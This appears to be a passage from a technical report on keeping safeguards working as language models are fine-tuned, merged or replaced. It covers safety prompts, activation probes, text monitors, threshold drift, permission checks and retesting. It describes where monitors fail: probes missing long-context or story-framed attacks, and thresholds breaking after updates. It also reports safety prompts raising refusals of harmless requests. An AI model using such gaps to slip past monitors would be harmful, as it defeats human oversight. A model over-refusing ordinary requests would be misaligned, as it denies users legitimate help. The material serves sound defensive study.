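| Model | Exam, baseline | Exam, safety prompt | Conversations, baseline | Conversations, safety prompt | Provocative questions, baseline | Provocative questions, safety prompt |
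|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

The safety prompt helped every model on every test, but by different amounts. On the exam, it lowered the failure rate by 46 points for Grok 3 and by 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 3 also became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option, while the other four models lost only 1.0 point on average across this exam and a similar one. In conversations where the model had enough information to answer, the safety prompt did not make it more likely to ask for clarification or refer the patient elsewhere.

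Even with the safety prompt, every model failed on more than half of the provocative questions. Handler and colleagues conclude that health systems can use such prompts as a baseline safeguard but should not rely on them as the main one. They tested one simple prompt and used language models to judge the open-ended answers. All five models now have successors, which may respond differently to the same prompt.

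### When the weights change underneath the prompt

Fine-tuning, merging or replacing the core doesn't change the system prompt's text, but the text works only because training makes the core follow it. The same prompt can therefore produce different behaviour after an update.

Tice and colleagues trained one core with added text about harmful AI and another on ordinary text. A prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant reduced misaligned choices by six points in the first core, but by little more than one point in the second.

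Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of a safety prompt after fine-tuning, in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, with or without Meta's recommended safety prompt in the training examples. They then sent the fine-tuned models 400 directly harmful requests, again with or without the safety prompt. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at the highest level of harmfulness.

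| Fine-tuning | Tested without the safety prompt | Tested with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Mathematics, without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Mathematics, with the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Fine-tuning without the safety prompt weakened the model's refusals, but adding the prompt afterwards restored most of the protection. When the training examples included the prompt, the model was less safe with it than without it. Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models are least safe on inputs in the same format as the training data, and here the training had repeatedly paired the safety text with plain mathematical answers.

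They therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it at deployment. This departs from the common practice of using one format throughout, and it slightly lowered accuracy. With the safety prompt present, the model fine-tuned without it solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33.5% for the model fine-tuned with it.

The method offers little protection when an attacker controls the fine-tuning. In *MetaDefense* (2025), attacks on a small Qwen model fine-tuned this way succeeded 63.5% of the time after 20 passes through the data and 75.3% after 100. With ordinary fine-tuning, the rates were 41.4% and 74.3%.

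Training that rewards only the user's satisfaction can also reduce obedience to the system prompt. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, trained four small models this way and had a language model score their compliance from 0 to 1. When system and user instructions conflicted, compliance fell from 0.56–0.64 to 0.49–0.51. Their own method instead solves a constrained problem:

maximise the user's score, subject to average system-prompt compliance ≥ 0.7

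One training method penalizes disobedience, raising the penalty while compliance is below 0.7 and lowering it when compliance is above 0.7. With this method, compliance in conflicts reached 0.68–0.70, and the user's score also rose. A developer who plans further training can therefore make obedience an explicit target.

Fine-tuning can also change a prompt's side effects. Before fine-tuning, adding a safety prompt to Qwen3-1.7B raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.4% to 7.6%. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of system-prompt compliance, the same prompt raised it from 1.9% to 28.1%. The prompt still reduced successful jailbreaks, so a test that measured only jailbreaks would not have shown the added refusals.

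Other experiments test how well models follow instructions in general, rather than system prompts in particular. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9,600 factual questions and answers. Afterwards, the share of length instructions they followed had fallen by 11 percentage points, and the share they followed of instructions about structure or specific content, such as required endings, had fallen by at least 55 points. Their typical answer shrank from 190 words to 20. If the wholesaler's catalogue adapter is trained on similarly short answers, it might make the assistant stop following a rule to end every answer about acids with a safety warning.

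The nearest evidence on merging comes from *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which combined models trained for mathematics, tool use and search. On a small Llama model, every merging method tested made instruction following somewhat worse, but on a Qwen model the paper's own method improved it. The experiment did not test whether the merged models followed the system prompt when a user contradicted it.

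There appear to be no published tests of whether a model still follows an operator's own rules after someone loads an adapter, stacks two adapters or merges models. The evidence on fine-tuning comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. An operator therefore has to test the actual combination with the prompt it will run with.

### Rules that suit a prompt

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides rules for model behaviour into hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can change. Hard rules cover catastrophic risks and direct physical harm, for example. Tone, level of detail and format are defaults, and a system prompt is a natural place to change them.

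Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, built a similar division into Qwen3-8B. They trained into the weights a fixed global policy that covers risks such as violent extremism. Operators describe further risk categories in the prompt and choose whether the model should comply, redirect the user or refuse. The model checks each request against the global policy first and considers the operator's categories only if it finds no global risk. The researchers also trained the model to refuse when a prompt tries to permit a global risk.

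On public safety tests, the model averaged 95.9% safe answers with only the global policy active, compared with 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B. The global policy is still a trained disposition, which fine-tuning can erode, although Si and colleagues describe it as impossible to override.

The system prompt is a good place for rules that apply to one deployment or change often, if an occasional failure is tolerable. The wholesaler could use it to tell the assistant to recommend certain products for food preparation areas, pass customers to a human in certain situations, and ask for a registration number before discussing an order. If the wholesaler starts serving schools, it can rewrite these rules the same day without affecting anyone else who uses the core.

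A prompt is a poor place for a secret, because a single wrong answer can reveal it. It is also the wrong place for a limit on money or access if one violation would be serious, since ordinary software can enforce the limit whatever the model outputs. A rule meant to constrain the operator cannot depend on a prompt that the operator can edit. This problem gets worse as models follow their system prompts more closely. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gains control of the system prompt could use a highly obedient model to produce harmful content, so they recommend strict control over who can change the prompt.

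## Putting safety in external monitors and permission checks

A rule in the system prompt works only when the core follows it. Monitors and permission checks sit outside the core and can stop an answer or action the core has already produced. Some still depend on the core because they read its activations or prose.

### What each layer reads

A text monitor is usually a language model smaller than the core, and it gives each text a score for harm. The simplest kind of activation probe, a linear probe, calculates

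score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations at one layer, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The system flags the request if the score reaches a threshold T. Some safety adapters contain a similar classifier but use it to change the answer.

| Layer | What it reads | Main cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | Questions and answers | Running a second model | Its policy and the style of its training text |
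| Activation probe | The core's activations | Collecting labelled examples | One set of weights |
| Permission check | Commands to a tool | Writing and maintaining the rules | The tool's commands and records |

Probes need little extra computation because the core has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

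### False positives, thresholds and AUROC

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful requests that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a probe gives five harmless requests the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four harmful requests the scores 5, 7, 8 and 9. If it flags scores of 6 or higher, it flags one of the five harmless requests (20%) and three of the four harmful ones (75%).

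AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't use a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95.

Suppose an update to the core raises every score by 2. The order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But with the threshold still at 6, the probe flags 40% of the harmless requests and all of the harmful ones. If the update lowers every score by 2 instead, the probe flags no harmless requests and only half of the harmful ones.

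Even a low false-positive rate can be a burden when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches every harmful request and has a false-positive rate of 1% stops about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

### Monitors in production

Anthropic has published figures for a system that stops Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every conversation while the model writes and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text monitor made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the probe's and monitor's scores with nearly equal weights.

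Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three earlier ones. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text monitors for question and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
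| One text monitor reading both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small text monitor, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text monitor | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, but the weakness rates come from small counts. Testers found 13 weaknesses in the oldest design and one in the newest, and put different amounts of effort into each. Anthropic had earlier reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for its first system of this kind, so most of the fall to 0.05% happened before the company added probes.

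The team also tested probes on about 7,000 stored attempts to get past the safeguards, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the best probe on its own. That probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text monitors did. Probes and text monitors tended to make different mistakes, which is probably why combining them worked better than combining two text monitors.

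Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a text monitor for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The text monitor was the same model with a detection prompt.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long inputs | Missed attacks over several turns |
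|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Older attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the input | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |

The long inputs ran to as many as a million tokens, mostly harmless code. A probe that averages over every token dilutes the few that matter. The probe Google selected uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, so a short harmful passage still counts. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked but raised the training cost 22-fold.

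Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A provider that weighted these errors differently would get different error rates from the same probe. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores to the text monitor produced fewer errors than using either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while the text monitor missed 21%.

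Both companies' figures are about a year old, and both models have successors.

### Text monitors after a change of core

A text monitor can read any core's answers, but it may not judge them equally well. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) used eight models' answers to the same 6,795 harmful requests to measure how often a monitor reversed its verdict on an answer when retrieved documents accompanied the request. The rate varied widely with the model that wrote the answer. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the fewest reversals when the monitor was either of two versions of Llama Guard, but the most when it was gpt-oss-20B. An operator who replaces the core therefore can't assume that the monitor will stay as consistent.

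*ExpGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect from training a monitor for specialised fields. When a larger model wrote the example answers used in training, the monitor did better on the paper's own specialised test but slightly worse on older public tests. The paper attributes the difference to style, since older or smaller models wrote many of the answers in the public tests. If that is right, a monitor trained on answers from one generation of models may be slightly less accurate on answers from the next.

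Changing the policy a monitor enforces can matter more than changing the core it monitors. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) tested existing monitors on the detailed harm categories in RobloxGuard-Eval. Some scored below 30% on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items found with the share of flags that are correct, though most of these had done far better on general safety tests. The cleaning wholesaler could likewise buy a monitor that catches requests for poison gas but misses sales to unregistered buyers.

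None of these three tests measured a fixed text monitor's detection and false positives before and after fine-tuning the core behind it. Text monitors don't depend on particular weights, but it is still unclear how much accuracy they lose after an ordinary update.

### Probes after fine-tuning and quantization

Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and then changed the models in twelve ways. Each of the 2,520 comparisons tested one probe at one layer before and after one update.

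| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter beside the core | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter folded into the core | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter trained on a quantized core (QLoRA) | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Folding an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, as expected, since the calculation is the same. Duan folded in one adapter at a time, so the result doesn't cover merges of several models. Quantization did little harm by itself, but QLoRA did the most damage.

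The damage also varied with the monitoring task. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. This last group stayed fairly accurate even after training on refusals, so retraining a behaviour does not always disable the related probe. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal data, which may partly explain why the personal-data probes degraded most often.

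The information was usually still present in the new activations. New probes that Duan trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Another repair, realignment, takes less work and needs no labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new cores and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x′ into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then scores Ax′ instead of x′. Of the 216 comparisons tested, 111 needed repair, and realignment fixed them all. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. But the personal-data probes returned to about their original AUROC of 0.855.

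### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A deployed probe's threshold must also remain valid. In 18 comparisons, Shire and Kim (2026, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*) froze the probe and a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the core with a later public version.

In the worst case, replacing the pretrained Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If the wholesaler's customers asked 1,000 harmless questions a day, the probe would stop about 151 of them instead of 10. The detection rate for harmful requests also rose, from 40% to 79%.

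Updating the instruction-tuned Mistral from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. Detection fell from 74% to 37%, although AUROC barely moved (0.978 to 0.973). False alarms fell to about one eighteenth of their earlier rate, so an operator who tracked only customer complaints might mistake this failure for an improvement.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. With a looser threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the rate doubled in only five. It more than tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though a standard measure of similarity between their activations never fell below 0.993 out of 1.

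Duan's results are compatible with Shire and Kim's because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks requests, while the false-positive rate also depends on the threshold. Duan found that fine-tuning often damages the ranking. Shire and Kim found that the threshold can fail even when the ranking is nearly intact, so some of the probes that passed Duan's AUROC test may have had thresholds that no longer worked.

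The two studies disagree about how often the ranking gets worse. None of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons failed by Duan's criteria, nor did their nine LoRA runs. Shire and Kim picked the best layer for each probe and averaged activations over the prompt, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the last token. Shire and Kim's choices may make a probe more robust, but neither study isolated their effect.

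A shift and a change of spread explain most of the threshold failures. If harmless scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, then

new score ≈ μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

This formula matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons across several layers. Using the shift alone gave a match that close in 46. If scores follow a bell curve, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. An update that raises the mean by one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to about 9%. If the update also widens the spread by a fifth, the rate reaches about 13%.

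Safety training shifted the probe's threshold more than general training did. After 25 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety examples, it was 21 times its target. Repairing a core's refusals may therefore increase false positives from the probe that monitors it.

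### Resetting the threshold

Realignment often restores the ranking without restoring the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of realignment on three groups of nine updates. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a rotation (the orthogonal Procrustes method), it was off by that much in 13 cases.

A realignment map is approximate, and small errors affect decisions at the threshold more than they affect the ranking. If the map makes every score too high by a fifth of a standard deviation, the ranking doesn't change, but the false-positive rate for normally distributed scores rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

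Resetting the threshold solves this problem. The operator keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them with the new core and moves the threshold until it flags 1% of them. In the earlier example, where the update raised every score by 2, moving the threshold from 6 to 8 would again flag one of the five harmless requests and three of the four harmful ones. Shire and Kim reset thresholds on 1,000 stored prompts in nine comparisons, which brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

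Resetting a probe's threshold can't repair a damaged ranking, and it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, detection ended at 35%, down from 40% before the update. A probe whose AUROC has fallen needs to be realigned or retrained before its threshold is reset.

The stored prompts also have to resemble real traffic. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 5% of one collection of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the probe flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words. A probe trained on the new model itself flagged 27%, so the main problem was the calibration text. The wholesaler should therefore store real customer questions about acids and bleach, because general conversation would set the threshold too low.

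### Moving a probe to another model

A core from another family may have a different number of activations, in which case the old probe can't run on it. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each prompt through its similarity to a fixed set of anchor prompts. For anchor aᵢ, they calculate the angle

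rᵢ = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

where g(x) joins the activations from all layers on prompt x. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 angles, whatever its size, so a probe trained on one model's angles can read another's.

For each type of task, these probes kept an average of at least 85% of their AUROC margin over chance after moving to another model. On two sets of safety prompts, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 and from 0.875 to 0.836. The method failed on some models. A transferred probe that predicted whether gpt-oss-20B would solve mathematics problems scored 0.52, barely above chance, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Anchors also reduced the loss from fine-tuning a single model. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals, ordinary probes lost about 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, while anchored probes lost at most about 0.04.

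Alpman and Altun instead use 600 neutral sentences to rotate one model's activations to match another's. On three of their four main tasks, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the new model. On the fourth, about true and false statements, they kept 86%. On XSTest, with 5% false alarms, the rotated probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts and a newly trained one caught 86%. The anchor method caught 6% or 41% in the same test, depending on the type of probe.

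Moving probes for a model's own behaviour, such as sycophancy, was harder. A sycophantic model changes its answer to agree with the user. AUROC for one type of sycophancy probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because different prompts make different models sycophantic, so the correct labels change with the model. Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe whenever the original labelled text is available.

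Probes may not need any conversion to work on closely related models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes from four pretrained models unchanged to their instruction-tuned successors and to versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

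The probes' default threshold again did worse than their ranking. On a second test set, the probes at that threshold flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 38% to 68% when applied to the models trained on reasoning. Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the prompt's text. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but by as little as 0.03 on the second set, so the probes partly respond to alarming wording.

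### What a permission check can enforce

The wholesaler's permission check doesn't use the core's weights, activations or prose. Fine-tuning, stacking, merging or replacing the core may change how often the model tries to place a forbidden order, but the check still blocks every one.

The order limit holds only if every route to the ordering system passes through the check. If the wholesaler later gives the assistant a separate tool for urgent orders and forgets to add the limit, the model can exceed it using that tool.

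The check also needs facts from a source that the model can't alter. Suppose the model fills in a "registered business" field on each order from the conversation. A customer then only has to persuade the model to pass the check, so it is little stronger than a system prompt. If the software instead looks up the registration number in a database and confirms that it belongs to the logged-in account, the customer can't pass the check by persuading the model.

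Software can enforce only rules that it can test. It can enforce a limit of twenty litres of drain cleaner per account per day if it keeps a running total, because a limit on single orders would allow two orders of twenty. It can't enforce a ban on selling to anyone who plans to make chlorine gas, because the order doesn't record the customer's plans. The wholesaler could block any basket containing both acid and bleach, but this would also stop restaurants that use the two safely.

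The permission check also doesn't cover harmful text. If a customer asks how to make chlorine gas and the model explains, there is nothing to block because the model hasn't sent a command to any tool. Preventing that answer requires a core that refuses or a monitor that reads the conversation.

A permission check has false positives too, such as a blocked order from a large restaurant that needs forty litres. The wholesaler can send blocked orders to a manager for approval. A probe's threshold can drift when the core changes, but the limit stays fixed, so a sudden rise in blocked orders after an update suggests the model is behaving differently.

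### When someone else runs the weights

Anyone who downloads a public core can leave out the monitors and connect it to their own tools without permission checks. The developer may publish a probe with the weights, but can't make anyone use it. Even someone who uses the probe may fine-tune the core and keep the old threshold, without knowing that the probe now misses half of what it used to catch.

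Permission checks on other people's systems still apply when a stranger runs a copy of the model without monitors, so the copy can't exceed the wholesaler's order limits. But it can still explain how to make chlorine gas, or place the order with a shop that has no limit.

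## Testing whether safety survived a change

A change to one layer can disable a safeguard in another, for example, when safety training shifts a probe's threshold. An operator therefore has to retest the whole system after every change, including the unchanged layers.

### The retest, step by step

The operator first records a baseline by listing the safety properties the system must keep, setting the lowest acceptable score for each, and measuring them with every layer in place. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call such a list a production contract. Their example, for a coding assistant, requires a pass rate above 95% on database code and no security violations. The record should also include the version of each layer, the sampling settings and the judge, meaning the model or person that scores the answers. A difference in any of these could be mistaken for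 an effect of the change.

The next step is to apply the changes, preferably one at a time. If a change involves a downloaded adapter, two quick checks come first. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) requires that the adapter's declared base model match the core exactly and that its weight change be large enough to matter. Only 7.5% of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed. One adapter offered for Llama-3.1 had been trained on Llama-3, and including it in a merge increased the loss on school mathematics from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Aharon and colleagues also score each adapter alone, which helps distinguish a bad adapter from a bad merge.

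The operator then runs the baseline prompts through the assembled system. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automatic gate that at first rejected a prompt revision because one test item was missing, which raised the failure rate from one in 90 to one in 89. The gate now compares only items scored under both versions.

The comparison comes next and uses retention above the floor for each property. The figures below are invented for a hypothetical case in which the cleaning wholesaler has merged its catalogue and bookkeeping models.

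| Property | Floor | Before | After | Retention | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help make poison gas | 10% | 90% | 86% | 95% | 90% |
| Grades disguised requests correctly | 25% | 85% | 55% | 50% | 90% |
| Warns about mixing acid and bleach | 5% | 95% | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Blocks orders over the limit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Average retention is 85%, which hides the fact that the model has lost half of its ability to recognise harm.

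Finally, the operator accepts the change if every property meets its minimum, repairs the system if a known fix exists, and otherwise returns to the old version. The wholesaler could add a text monitor for disguised requests or reject the merge. A repair is another change, so it requires a full retest, including harmless questions that the repaired model may now refuse. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) sets out a similar acceptance rule for a model's abilities. Under that rule, a check that nobody ran counts as a failure, and accuracy on each earlier release's test may fall by at most five points.

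Changes can also happen without the operator's knowledge. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect a silent change by the provider, although chance could also explain it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, prompt templates or document collection changes. Customers of hosted models should also run these tests on a schedule.

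### Why testing the parts is not enough

An operator with 20 adapters can test each one alone with 20 retests. Testing combinations takes many more:

pairs = 20 × 19 / 2 = 190

triples = 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140

With 300 prompts per retest, testing each adapter alone takes 6,000 answers, testing every pair takes 57,000 and testing every triple takes 342,000. A twenty-first adapter would add one single-adapter test, 20 pairs and 190 triples.

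Testing each change on its own misses failures that appear only when changes are combined. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such failures in the software around a Qwen3-32B model. They combined updates to its prompts, memory, skills and tools that were each safe and useful on their own. In their illustration, a prompt update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and a memory update adds a new account to the list of those accounts. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, but together they do.

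| Test | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In each unsafe triple, all three pairs had been safe. The experiment did not involve adapters, so its rates do not predict how often stacked adapters fail, but merging safe models can also produce an unsafe one.

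### Choosing which combinations to test

The simplest way to reduce testing is to rule out combinations that can't occur. If 12 of the 20 adapters are for tasks and eight are for languages, and the software loads at most one of each, there are only 96 possible pairs and no triples.

An operator can also screen combinations by what their parts can do. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined the 211,575 possible pairs of 651 agent skills that were individually safe. It flagged a pair for closer inspection if the two skills' combined capabilities matched a forbidden pattern. For example, reading private files and sending data over the network are both common capabilities, but together they allow a leak.

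For the remaining combinations, *TestifAI* (2026) describes covering arrays, small sets of tests that include every pair of settings at least once. If the wholesaler has four task adapters, four language adapters and four system prompts, there are 64 complete systems, but 16 tests can cover every pair. Each task adapter runs once with each language adapter, and the prompts rotate so that each is also tested with every adapter. This method assumes that most failures involve only a few components, and it can miss failures that need a particular combination of all three. The operator should therefore add tests of the systems with the most users and those where a failure would do the most harm.

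Similarity between adapters is a poor basis for the choice. *Mostly Reading* (2026) merged 200 pairs of adapters trained on different documents and found almost no correlation between the change in accuracy and the distance between their weights or subjects. *PermDoRA* (2026) found that the angle between two updates was not enough to explain interference. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better predictions from adding gradient and activation signals, but its figures come from a simulator and pilot runs.

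### How many prompts are enough

A system that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 prompts in a retest, if the prompts are independent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zero failures in 300 prompts therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but a rate of 1% remains possible. With 10,000 similar requests a month, that rate would mean about 100 failures.

If a system has no failures on n prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. When many combinations are tested, some can pass by luck. If all 190 pairs of adapters had a failure rate of 1%, about nine would get through 300 prompts without a failure.

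The prompts also have to be independent. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives 300 answers, but if the model always treats a given prompt the same way, there are only 30 separate tests. Zero failures would then be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

An operator comparing two versions can learn more from a small test by looking at the prompts on which the verdict changed. If ten prompts went from safe to unsafe and two went the other way, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, according to an exact McNemar test.

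### Safety scores need capability scores beside them

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026) that a fine-tuned model's safety score means little without a measure of how well the model works. They trained LoRA adapters for four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four combinations of settings for each, and then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four collections.

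Some models became incoherent after training on multiple-choice science questions. They often answered the safety questions with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, classified many of these answers as unsafe. The harmfulness rate it measured for Qwen3-8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, probably in part because of such errors. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Llama Guard flagged about 99% of the answers from a set of broken adapters that only repeated words, while GPT-4o classified none of 300 as harmful.

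The choice of questions also changed the result. Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics was safer than the original model on one set of questions and less safe on another. A judge that counted refusals and one that looked for harmful content sometimes gave different results on whether the smallest Llama was improving.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA, which corrects an adapter after training. They compared its safest version with its most accurate one.

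| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | Qwen3-8B, science accuracy | Qwen3-8B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| Plain LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

An operator who measured only harmful answers would choose the safest Llama version and lose most of what the training had taught the model, even though the most accurate version was nearly as safe. On Qwen3-8B, both corrected versions were less accurate and less safe than plain LoRA.

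Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict and can reveal incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the model's task. For example, a model that only picks from lists should get harmful multiple-choice questions.

### Scores that vary between runs

Safety scores also vary when nothing important has changed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (June 2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models on 440 harmful requests. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on ordinary instructions complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

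A single finished model's score also varied between tests, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One model criticised the user for a racist request in one run and complied in another. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating each measurement and testing all the sampling settings available to users. If the wholesaler's repeated baseline runs differ by four points, a three-point fall after an update is weak evidence of damage.

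Repeating a test does not correct a biased judge. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions. An automatic judge flagged 5.2% of its Korean answers to harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, but found no clear change in English. Three native Korean speakers, who did not know which version had written each answer, also found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. One of the authors, reading under the same conditions, found no clear rise.

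The judge also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless questions, so part of the increase was probably due to a change in style. Subtracting this reduces the rise from 12.7 points to 7.2. Operators can make the same correction by including harmless prompts in both rounds of testing. The damage in Korean persisted when the training data contained no Korean, so the retest should cover every language that customers use.

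Developers still need to test a model's safety after further training, even if they know what type of data it was trained on. *SafeTune* (2026) compared 16 combinations of model and subject and found that the loss of safety depended on both. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made some models safer and others less safe.

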